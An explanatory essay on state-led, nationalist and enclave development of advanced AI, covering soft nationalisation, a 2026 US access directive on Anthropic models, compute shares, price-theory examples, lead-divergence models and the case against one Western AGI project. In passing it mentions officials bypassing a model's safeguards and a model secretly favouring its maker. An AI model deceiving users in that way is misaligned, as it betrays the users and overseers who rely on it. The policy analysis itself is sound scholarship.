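# State-led and nationalist development of advanced AI: who would gain and who would hold power

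## What state-led and nationalist development mean

Private companies build most advanced artificial intelligence today. Governments could start directing that work themselves, or press their own companies to do it for national advantage, and several have begun to move toward this. The choice would help determine who earns the money from AI and who decides how others may use it.

*State-led development* means that a government directs the building of the most advanced AI through one central programme, whether or not it owns the firms that do the work. *Nationalist development* means that several countries or blocs each build advanced AI for their own advantage and restrict what rivals can obtain. The builders may be state bodies, private firms or both. An *enclave* is a closed site, zone or bloc that builds or runs AI and has few economic links to the society around it. Economists have long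 used the word for mines and plantations that export everything they produce and buy almost nothing locally.

The terms overlap because they describe different things. "State-led" describes who directs the work, "nationalist" how many rivals there are, and "enclave" how far the results spread. A national crash programme, in which a government gathers its best researchers and chips to beat another country to some goal, is both state-led and nationalist. Development is nationalist but not state-led when private companies compete across a border under export rules that keep the best chips from the other side. A central programme that a government directed, and whose results it then gave to the world, would be state-led but hardly nationalist. Any of these builders could work inside an enclave.

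Much of the debate is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Until AGI is built, the contest is over *frontier models*, the most capable models that exist at a given time. A *single project* would be one organisation that did all the frontier development in a country or alliance.

Real cases fit these categories loosely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would gather frontier research into a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Nobody has set one up. The European Union plans to support large computing clusters through its public AI Gigafactories programme, but progress is slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares the programme with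 OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. In June 2025 the European Commission had 76 non-binding expressions of interest and Stargate had its first Nvidia chips. By December Stargate was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. China's government is pressing its central state-owned enterprises to invest in computing capacity. The closest example of the enclave is a forecast in the Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which describes a possible later stage of US policy with classified development and secure facilities for selected models.

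| Arrangement | Who directs the work | Rivals | How far the results travel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state programme | One government | None at home | As far as that government allows | Predicted: Aschenbrenner's "Manhattan Project for AI" |
| Rival state programmes | Several governments | A few | Mostly to each government's own country and allies | Real in part: EU AI Gigafactories and Chinese state investment, both in computing capacity rather than models |
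| Rival national firms | Company managers, within government limits | Several firms in each country | To paying customers, except where export rules forbid it | Real: US and Chinese AI companies |
| Closed enclaves | Whoever runs the site or bloc | Any number | Barely past the gate | Possible: classified US development in secure facilities |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their land, power, capital and supply chains so that together they stay ahead of authoritarian states. Such a bloc would be a nationalist arrangement on a larger scale. It would become an enclave only if it stopped trading in AI with countries outside it, or if its data centres did little business with the towns around them.

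### Compute, weights and who can switch a model off

Every arrangement in the table depends on *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a large file of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who holds it and has enough compute can run the model. Most leading companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as *open weights*, which anyone can download and run. Publication is hard to reverse because the copies sit on machines the developer does not control. Compute is much easier to monitor and ration, partly because so few firms make the chips. According to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI index, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

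### Four things a programme can distribute

A programme that builds advanced AI has four different things to hand out, and arguments about "who gains" often run them together.

- **Ownership** is legal title to the company, the chips and the weights.
- **Day-to-day control** is the power to decide what to train, whom to hire and when to release a model.
- **Access** is permission to use the models.
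- **Income**, in a loose sense, covers rents, wages, taxes and consumer surplus. A *rent* is income above what was needed to bring a product to market, which a seller usually earns because it has few rivals. *Consumer surplus* is the value that users get from a product beyond the price they pay.

The owner does not necessarily hold the other three as well, as a short episode in June 2026 shows. On 12 June the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known US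 use of export control powers of this kind. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and the company restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

During those eighteen days the government owned no part of Anthropic and did not run it. Shareholders kept their shares, and managers still made nearly all of the daily decisions. The government took control only of access to the two models. Anthropic lost income because it could not sell them, though nobody else received that income, and users lost whatever value they had been getting from the models.

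The public record on whether the order was justified is one-sided. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had shown it only a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company has an obvious interest in that account. The Cairo Review adds that much of the detail remains classified or in dispute, and that Amazon's cloud business reportedly first alerted officials. If so, a supplier of computing capacity also influenced who could use the model. Governments do not always need an order to restrict access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

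Most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not determine who may use it, because cloud companies rent many of these systems to distant customers. It adds that some supercomputers belong to owners based in another country. "American compute" can therefore mean chips on American soil, chips that American companies own, or chips that American companies use.

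### Where things stand in late 2026

Most of the world's advanced compute is in the United States by any of the usual measures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up, and includes chips that China makes for itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adds up the performance of known machines. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures the power capacity of data centres that it identifies as built for AI.

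| What the researchers counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Power capacity of AI data centres (*AI climate trajectories*) | 2024 | 67% | Not stated |
| The same, if companies carry out their published plans | 2030 | 73% | About 5% |

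The American share looks solid and is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI figures, puts the United States' share of the compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report. China's share of compute is lower because it relies on weaker chips.

The figures for China are less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI data, treats its own numbers for China as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. It left China out of its chart of planned expansion because it had too little information, which is a good reason to discount the 5% for 2030. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million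 Nvidia H100 chips, and its middle estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. Even a generous correction for all this would leave China well behind. Europe would be even further behind, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5%.

Private firms own most of these machines. Epoch AI found from chip purchase data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Revenue is similarly lopsided so far, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

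Governments, meanwhile, are increasing their control over AI, though unevenly. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord that the heads of the main US companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The Democrats who take over Congress in January want binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties were also pushing for stricter controls on chip exports in November.

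### Soft nationalisation

Governments can gradually tighten their control of private AI firms through contracts, rules, stakes and demands for access, without taking the firms over. This is usually called *soft nationalisation*. The Cairo Review sets out a plausible order in which these measures could come in the United States.

It begins with *visibility*. Companies report on their models and large computing clusters, submit to evaluations and disclose incidents. Next comes *conditional permission*, under which officials have a say over some training runs and releases, limit who may use risky abilities, and restrict the publication of weights. *Operational integration* goes much further. Part of the development becomes classified, the government directs some of the company's computing capacity and gives it priority for chips and electricity, and selected models move into secure facilities.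 *Hard nationalisation*, in which the state takes over the company, goes further still. The essay predicts this only if the milder measures fail or a crisis intervenes, because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

Forms of state involvement differ in how they affect access, day-to-day control, ownership and income. Reporting duties give a government information but change none of these. Permissions change who has access, and integration shifts much of the day-to-day control. Ownership changes only through a purchase or a seizure. The degree of state control is a poor guide to who ends up with the money. A government can tax an AI company heavily, or take a stake in it, without interfering in its decisions. It can also buy a company outright at the market price, which leaves the former owners as rich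 as before.

In practice, the order is only rough. The June directive severely restricted access before the United States had any settled procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Cairo Review essay predicts that control will keep growing through improvised responses to crises rather than through legislation. It names four developments that could lead Washington to take more control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. These are one analyst's judgements, and the essay attaches no probabilities to them.

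People also disagree about what "nationalisation" means. R Street, a US think tank that opposes government control of AI, uses "hard" nationalisation for outright government ownership and "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. By those definitions, the June directive was neither. A narrower term has some merit, since banks and drug makers report a great deal to governments but are not usually considered nationalised. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for a full state takeover of the companies, arguing that oligarchs should not hold such a dangerous technology.

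China's government already influences private firms through party channels, security reviews, model registration, public purchasing and the allocation of compute. An essay in The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Because Beijing can steer firms this way, it has less need to take them over, and doing so could lose it the researchers and commercial drive that made its leading labs valuable. The essay concludes that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to directing its companies in practice.

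Open weights limit what either government can do. An order like the June directive works only on a model that its developer still hosts, and each such order gives foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that no one can withdraw. The Cairo Review predicts that Chinese open-weight models will gain users abroad for that reason, but it gives no figures on how many customers have switched.

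## Economic theory: who gains from one supplier, rival suppliers or closed blocs

A government that can cut foreign customers off from a model can also raise the price they pay for it. Basic price theory is enough to work out who gains and who loses from each choice. The numbers in the following example are invented.

### One supplier with customers at home and abroad

Suppose AI services come in identical units and buyers differ in how much a unit is worth to them. At a price P, they buy Q = 100 − P units, so nobody buys at 100 and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Every unit costs 20 to supply, mostly for electricity and chip time. This excludes the cost of developing the AI model, which comes in later. At any price, half the buyers live in the supplier's own country and half live abroad.

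If the supplier sells at cost, the price is 20 and buyers take 80 units. The buyer willing to pay the most would have paid almost 100 and so gains almost 80, while the buyer willing to pay the least gains almost nothing. The average gain is 40, so users get 80 × 40 = 3,200 in consumer surplus, 1,600 at home and 1,600 abroad. No other price produces a larger combined gain for users and the supplier, because everyone who values a unit above its cost buys one.

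Suppose instead that a single home firm has no rivals and sets the price that maximizes its profit. Its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40 and P is 60. The firm earns 1,600, and users gain 800, split evenly between home and abroad. The remaining 800 is lost because the firm does not supply 40 further units that buyers value at more than their cost. The home country gains 2,000 (1,600 in profit and 400 for users), compared with 1,600 when the firm sold at cost, while foreign users' gain falls from 1,600 to 400.

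A government that cared only about its own country could do even better by making the firm sell at cost at home and charge 60 abroad. The home country would then gain 2,400, made up of 1,600 for home users and 800 in profit from foreign sales. Foreigners would still get 400. Restriction can therefore enrich a nation while shrinking the total gain, which here is 2,800 instead of the 3,200 under sale at cost. Foreigners lose 1,200 compared with sale at cost, of which 800 becomes home profit and 400 goes to no one.

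This result depends on three conditions, any of which could fail for AI. First, home users must be unable to resell their cheaper access to foreigners. A ban on resale is hard to enforce, and impossible to enforce once the weights are open. Second, the profit must stay at home. If foreign shareholders owned a quarter of the profit-seeking firm, 400 of its profit would go abroad and the home country would get 1,600, the same as under sale at cost. Third, enough of the customers must be foreign. If a share *h* of buyers are at home, the country gets 1,600 + 800*h* from the profit-seeking firm and 3,200*h* from sale at cost, so it prefers the firm only if *h* is below two-thirds, meaning that more than a third of buyers are foreign.

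Banning exports is a poor way to make money, so a government that does it needs some other reason. If the supplier sells at cost at home and sells nothing abroad, the home country gets 1,600, which is 800 less than when the supplier charged foreigners 60.

### A state programme that holds back supply

Security is the usual reason for a state programme to limit supply. Suppose it releases only 20 units because every further user is another chance for theft or misuse. If the units go to the buyers who value them most, the gain over cost falls from 80 on the first unit to 60 on the last, for a total of 20 × 70 = 1,400. The price doesn't change this total, only how the treasury and users split it. At 80, the price at which exactly 20 units find buyers, the treasury gets 1,200 and users get 200. At 50, the treasury gets 600 and users get 800. At 20, which equals the unit cost, users get all 1,400.

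At the low price of 20, buyers want 80 units but the programme has only 20, so officials must choose who gets them. If they hold a lottery, the average winner values a unit at only 60 and gains 40, so buyers' total gain falls to 800. If winners may resell, the units go to the buyers who value them most, but the winners keep most of the gain. Because a permit that costs 20 would sell for 80 on the open market, buyers also have a strong reason to lobby for one, and officials can hand them out as favours.

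Banning sales to foreigners on top of the 20-unit limit costs the home country a little more. If anyone may buy, the price is 80, the home country gains 1,300 and foreigners gain 100. If only home users may buy, the price at which all 20 units sell falls to 60, and the home country gains 1,200.

| Arrangement (development cost left out) | Home country | Foreigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at cost to everyone | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
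| One profit-seeking home firm, price 60 | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| At cost at home, 60 abroad | 2,400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| At cost at home, exports banned | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 20 units only, price 80 | 1,300 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 20 units only, at cost to the keenest buyers | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |

Compared with sale at cost, the 20-unit limit gives up 1,800, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1,800 of harm. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) makes a similar calculation for a whole economy, comparing autonomous AI with AI that only assists people. It finds that forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would be justified only by unmodelled benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because limiting who may use AI is different from limiting what AI may do. The amount is large, but not unreasonable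 if the danger is a catastrophe.

### What a second programme costs

Developing a frontier model is expensive, and every rival has to pay for it again. Call the cost F. One profit-seeking firm creates 2,400 − F. Two rivals that sell at cost create 3,200 − 2F, and taxpayers must cover both development bills, since a price of 20 pays only for running the model. The rivals come out ahead when

3,200 − 2F > 2,400 − F, which means F < 800.

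At an F of 500 the two rivals win by 2,200 to 1,900. At 1,000 they lose by 1,200 to 1,400.

Foreigners get 400 while they depend on the home firm. If their government builds its own supplier and sells at cost, they get 1,600 − F, so they gain from the second programme whenever F is below 1,200. When F is between 800 and 1,200, the programme benefits the country that builds it but leaves the world as a whole poorer. The home country opposes a rival that sells at cost, whatever F is, because it would lose 400. Much of the disagreement over whether "duplication" is wasteful probably arises because each side is counting different people's income.

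Without subsidy, the case for two suppliers is weaker. Suppose two private firms each choose how much to sell, taking the other's output as given (economists call this Cournot competition). Together they sell about 53 units at a price of about 47, and the total is roughly 2,844 − 2F. This is higher than the total with one firm only if F is below about 444. But each firm earns about 711 before development costs, so both would enter even if F were 600. The second firm's entry would then reduce the total, because part of what it earns comes from sales taken from the first.

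Closed blocs can be worse than either a single supplier or rival suppliers. If each half of the market shuts out the other's products and leaves its own profit-seeking firm in charge, both firms charge 60, as the single firm did. The world then pays F twice, and no user pays less. Competition for the same customers or a government that insists on sale at cost would lower the price, but more national programmes alone do not.

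In theory, the best arrangement is one supplier that sells at cost to the whole world, which creates 3,200 − F. But the home government has a reason to avoid this arrangement, because it would give up 800 by not charging foreigners more. The example also leaves out any effect of rivalry on the product. If competition cut the unit cost from 20 to 10, selling at cost would be worth 4,050, and two rivals would do better than the ideal single supplier as long as F was below 850.

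### How much of the value an innovator keeps

The profit-seeking firm in the example keeps 1,600 of the 2,400 it creates, or two-thirds. Real innovators have kept far less. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a 2004 estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American non-farm business had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first and that this share then shrank. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and reached the same conclusion.

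The arithmetic behind the fall from 7% to 2.2% is useful for thinking about AI. If a benefit lasts forever, the innovator's share of it starts at *a* and fades at a rate *d* each year, and the future is discounted at a rate *r*, then the innovator's share of the benefit's total present value is *a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*). To turn 7% into 2.2%, *d* must be a little over twice *r*. At a discount rate of 9%, for instance, innovators would lose about a fifth of their remaining share every year.

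Nordhaus wrote after the dot-com boom, when investors had valued internet firms as if the erosion would not happen. In his example, a "new economy" that makes up 5% of output raises its productivity growth from 5% to 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the surplus, far more than the historical record suggests they could expect, their firms would be worth $6 trillion more, close to the rise in share values between 1995 and 2000.

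AI developers might keep more than 2.2%. First, a supplier with few rivals starts with a larger share. If *a* were two-thirds, as in the demand example, and the share faded as fast as in Nordhaus's figures, the developer would keep about 21%. Second, the fading might slow or stop if a leader could use its AI to stay ahead. But several firms already sell competing models, and open weights let anyone with the hardware undercut them. Nordhaus measured an average over half a century of inventions, most of which had no owner as well placed as a lone AGI developer would be, so his figure is less useful as a forecast for AI than as a reason not to assume that the inventor gets rich.

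A deeper problem with applying Nordhaus's estimate to AI is that it treats everyone except innovators as one group. For most of the twentieth century, that group meant people who earned wages and spent them on cheaper goods. AI that replaces labour could split it into workers who lose and owners of capital who gain. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 70 and owners of capital 30. If AI takes over half of what workers did, output rises to 120 and the workers' share falls from 70% to 35%, then workers get 42 and owners of capital get 78. Even if the developer kept only 2.2% of the extra 20, less than half a unit, workers would still have lost 28.

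Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, call gains like those of the capital owners *quasi-rents*, meaning income that people receive from an innovation without necessarily having contributed to it. A government can tax such income without discouraging much useful effort, so everyone in a country could in principle gain. Whether they do depends on who owns the machines and what the state taxes, so workers may not gain even if innovators receive only a small share.

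If innovators kept as small a share of the gains from AI as they have from past technologies, a national programme would be a costly way to get rich, and a country might do better to buy AI and use it well. *AI's Economic Winners*, a 2026 essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes roughly this argument and treats deployment as fairly independent of development. It draws on Microsoft figures for the second half of 2025, in which the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. But those figures only count users, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around one.

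### When a lead lasts

Everything so far has taken the supplier's lead as given. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a lead would shrink and when it would feed on itself. His report for RAND, a US research organisation, models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- the **technology** gap, or how much more capable the leader's AI is;
- the **deployment** gap, or how much more of the leader's economic work AI does;
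- the **hardware** gap, or how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, in chips, data centres and power.

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. When investment responds slowly, ordinary capital takes time to adjust, so the income gap opens later.

The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps between leader and follower affect one another. The follower narrows each gap by copying, adopting and building. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its technology, better technology encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware, all of which tend to widen the gaps. Deployment cannot grow far beyond what the available hardware supports. Sytsma also allows for AI that speeds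 up its own improvement, in which case a lead in technology directly helps the leader extend it.

Where hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the blocs converge if

(catch-up rate in technology × catch-up rate in deployment) > (effect of use on technology × effect of technology on use).

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, both catch-up rates are 0.25 a year and the two effects are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the rates (0.0625) is larger than the product of the effects (0.005), so the lead fades. In his "development flywheel" example, both catch-up rates are 0.2 and both effects are 0.9. The product of the effects (0.81) is now larger than the product of the rates (0.04), so the lead grows even though AI never improves itself. Sytsma calls this self-widening condition *decisive economic advantage*.

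When hardware is scarce, use can grow only as fast as capacity, so the leader has to spend its income on chips before it can gain more experience. The blocs then converge if the catch-up rate in technology, multiplied by the difference between the catch-up rate in hardware and the reinvestment rate, exceeds the effect of use on technology multiplied by the reinvestment rate. In the case Sytsma calls the "stable gap", this is 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 against 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the gap stays bounded. Under the condition for plentiful hardware, the same settings make the blocs diverge, at 0.0225 against 0.08. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back, but it can also protect one. In the flywheel case, reinvestment is strong enough for the lead to grow even with scarce hardware, at 0.02 against 0.09, and slow investment only delays the outcome.

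Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth converged, and in about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for one setting, the technology gap's effect on itself. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and +0.50. A value above zero means that AI is self-improving and the gap widens whatever the other settings are. Five-eighths of the range is above zero, so the choice of range produced most of the divergence. The upper limit is not based on historical data. He derived it from estimates of how far automated research might accelerate software, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-improving AI. Roughly 1,500 runs would be expected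 to have a value below zero, and only 82 runs, or about one in twenty of that number, reached a 100-fold gap without self-improvement. In the runs that diverged but fell short of 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

Sytsma's account of what works against a growing lead survives this criticism. Sytsma tested "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to chips and its ability to add capacity, starting once the leader was five times richer. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the runs without self-improving AI and in 6.2% of the runs with it. Acting earlier helped in both cases. A rival's best policy therefore depends on whether AI is speeding up its own development, which the rival would have to judge before the gap became obvious.

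We can learn little from the model about state programmes as such, because each bloc acts as a single unit whoever runs it. Secrecy would presumably slow the follower's copying and so favour divergence, but closing off foreign markets might deprive the leader of experience and income, which would favour convergence. Sytsma also leaves out market power and explicit trade between the blocs, and treats hardware as a single quantity that money can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia, which dominates the market for advanced AI chips, relies on critical minerals from China. A follower that controls the supply of one such input could slow a much richer leader.

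### Countries that own neither the models nor the chips

Foreigners always gain something in the demand example because it includes only what they buy. But countries also sell things, and AI may lower the prices they receive. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what happens to poor countries whose exports rely on cheap labour or natural resources when rich countries find a way to need less of them.

Korinek and Stiglitz's labour model combines capital K, which includes skills, with raw labour L to produce output K^α × L^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. An innovation raises α, making production depend more on capital. This pushes wages up by increasing output, because producers rely more on whichever input is abundant (the "productivity effect"), and pushes them down by reducing labour's share of income (the "displacement effect"). Producers adopt the innovation once K/L is above 1 in the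 model's units, but wages rise only when K/L is above e^(1/(1−α)), or about 4.2 when α is 0.3. Between these two thresholds, firms gain from adopting the innovation but wages fall.

Suppose the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) is 2 and an innovation raises capital's share of income (α) from 0.3 to 0.4. World output rises by about 7%, but the wage falls by about 8%. A country that owns no capital and lives by exporting labour-intensive goods such as textiles would lose about 8% of its income, which could be disastrous if it was already near subsistence. With a K/L of 5, the same innovation would have raised the wage slightly, so poor countries do not necessarily lose, but nothing in a competitive market prevents them from losing.

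AI's effect on resource exporters could also depend on what they sell. AI that helps factories and power grids waste less would benefit the climate but hurt countries that rely on oil exports to pay for food. Exporters of rare earth metals could fare much better. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that China, which has accumulated a great deal of capital and skill, may be among the winners.

More capital may help workers in the long run. If a higher return on capital leads people to invest until the return falls back to its original level, and labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of, all the remaining gains go to labour. This result fails once a third input is scarce. Owners of land or natural resources can then absorb the gains, and labour can lose permanently. In the extreme case, where machines can do everything workers do, the cost of using machines determines the wage, and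 all the long-run gains from productivity go to the owners of the scarce resource. Electricity or chip-making capacity could conceivably be that resource, at least for as long as nobody could expand it quickly.

The sharpest difference between countries and individuals in this theory is that no institution can tax winning countries to compensate losing ones, as a government can with the people it governs. Voters in a winning country also have little reason to ask for such an institution. Monopoly adds to the problem, since Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to produce a few "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries that serve everyone else. In the demand example, a country might gain 400 as a customer but lose 600 as an exporter, leaving it 200 worse off than if AI had never arrived. Cheaper access alone might or might not make up the difference.

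All of this is theory from 2021, before chatbots were in general use, and its thresholds are in units that national accounts don't report. It comes with explicit warnings about how uncertain AI's effects are. It can show how a country could lose, but not which countries will.

### Why an enclave leaves little income around it

A country can host AI and still receive very little of the income. Development economists worked out why by studying mines and oil fields. A site's income reaches the surrounding economy when the site pays local workers, buys from local suppliers, sells its output to local firms for further processing, pays tax, or has local owners who spend their profits nearby. Economists call the connections with suppliers and processors *linkages*. A typical enclave mine has few linkages because it imports expensive machinery and ships its ore abroad for refining. It also employs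 few people, and its owners live elsewhere.

A hypothetical site has sales of 1,000. It spends 600 on imported equipment and sends 250 in profit to foreign owners. The other 150 stays in the local economy, with 40 going to wages, 60 to suppliers and 50 to tax. If each recipient spends half of what they receive on local goods, the 150 eventually grows to 300. A site with the same sales that left 600 behind would generate 1,200. Hiring a few more guards and cooks would add little to the 150, whereas an extra 150 in tax would double it. For a mine or an oil field, the local gain therefore depends almost entirely on the tax terms and on what the government does with the money.

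An enclave can also harm other industries in the same country. Large resource exports push up the country's currency, and sometimes its wages, which makes its other exports harder to sell. Economists call this *Dutch disease*, after the trouble natural gas caused for manufacturing in the Netherlands.

A data centre resembles a mine in most of these respects. Nearly every country imports the most valuable equipment, the site needs few workers once it is built, and its output leaves by cable. Its main local purchase is electricity, and if supply is tight, its heavy demand can raise the price for everyone else. Before construction, the host country has less bargaining power than an oil producer, because an AI company can often choose another country, while an oil company must go where the oil is. The host gains leverage after construction, because the buildings and power lines are expensive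 to move.

The comparison breaks down at the output, because turning ore into cars takes a refinery and a car industry, while using AI takes a connection, some skill and permission. A host country could therefore have many firms that build on the model running in its data centre. Whether it does depends largely on access rules and on how ready its people are to use AI. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large AI data centre with American partners and is also near the top of the Microsoft usage figures. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the high usage to fast internet and training in digital skills, which a country could have without any data centre.

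The same reasoning applies to a whole bloc. If members buy their chips, power and services from one another and refuse to sell AI to outsiders, outsiders get no wages, orders or tax revenue from the bloc. In the demand example, they also lose the 400 they would have gained if a profit-maximizing monopolist had sold to them.

### What such models cannot show

The "total" in all these examples is the sum of what people would pay. A poor clinic that badly needs a diagnosis but can offer only 5 counts for less than a rich firm willing to pay 90 for better slides. A unit of profit for a billionaire also counts the same as a unit saved by a farmer. Anyone who thinks the farmer's unit matters more could prefer a smaller total divided differently.

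Nobody knows the demand curve either. The Council on Foreign Relations reports economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. It also cites an Anthropic estimate that existing models could raise annual growth in US labour productivity by 1.8% over the coming decade. The two estimates measure different things, and Acemoglu's dates from 2024, but they are far enough apart to change whether a given F is worth paying. Two national programmes are a waste if AI's value is small, but if it is enormous, F hardly matters and the argument is about price and access.

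The models also assume an unusually well-behaved state, whose officials follow the stated policy, do not sell permits to friends, and know what the services cost. In the demand example, 1,200 paid to the treasury counts as a gain for the home country whether the treasury funds schools or a ruler's security police. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, so an accident that hurts both blocs cannot happen in his simulations. Price theory cannot settle whether a programme that could sell its model would choose to hide it, or whether state laboratories develop technology more cheaply than rival firms do. Answering the cost question requires evidence from programmes that governments have actually run.

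## Political theory: how one project or several would spread or concentrate power

The price examples assumed that officials carry out the policy they announce. Political theorists worry about officials who don't, and about who could stop them. If one organisation builds all of a country's advanced AI, few people may still be able to stop such officials.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025) compares a future in which the United States and its allies merge their AGI development into a single project with one in which several Western projects continue. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, leans against the merger, mainly because it expects a single project to concentrate power.

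### How a merger would concentrate power

The most obvious effect of merging developers into one project is that they would no longer compete. The project would have more chips, money and researchers than any developer it replaced, and fewer competent outsiders watching it. A company that suspects a competitor's model of secretly favouring its maker can test the model, publish the results and perhaps win customers. After a merger, few people outside the project would have the expertise to run such a test, and none would win customers by doing so. The project would also lose a commercial reason to show that its own models are safe and serve their users.

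A single project would also give outsiders less use of the technology. Competing companies have to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices, whereas a lone project could hold back its best model without losing customers to a rival. Forethought thinks access to later systems would matter far more than access to a good chatbot, because those systems might let people shape their lives in ways nobody yet can. A government could order its project to sell at cost, which in the demand example gave users more than any other arrangement. Competition doesn't guarantee access either, as the June directive showed, but Anthropic's customers could at least turn to its competitors. If there had been only a single Western project, its customers would have had no other supplier in the West.

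A single project would also grow closer to the executive branch. Forethought expects the US government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president and the rest of the government have limited attention. Five projects would have to share that attention and would each keep some independence, whereas a single project would get all of it, along with government resources unrelated to AI. The president would then have much more control over the project, and the project and the executive branch would act more like one institution and be less likely to check each other.

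Good design could weaken these effects. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The project could be required to disclose its capabilities and risk analysis, and the law could restrict its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But Forethought objects that a government can abandon such rules more easily than a company can escape competition. A company that stops selling good models loses its customers, while a state project that ignores its charter faces penalties only from the body that enforces it, which may by then be less powerful than the project.

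Forethought offers its conclusion against a single project as a best guess, in what it calls a rough research note, and describes the overall balance as very unclear. It is unsure whether centralising would intensify or ease a race with China, and it allows that regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, which would weaken the case for several projects. The conclusion also depends on how one ranks the dangers. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a more careful project. Forethought also expects the gap between a good and a bad single project to be larger than the gap between one project and several.

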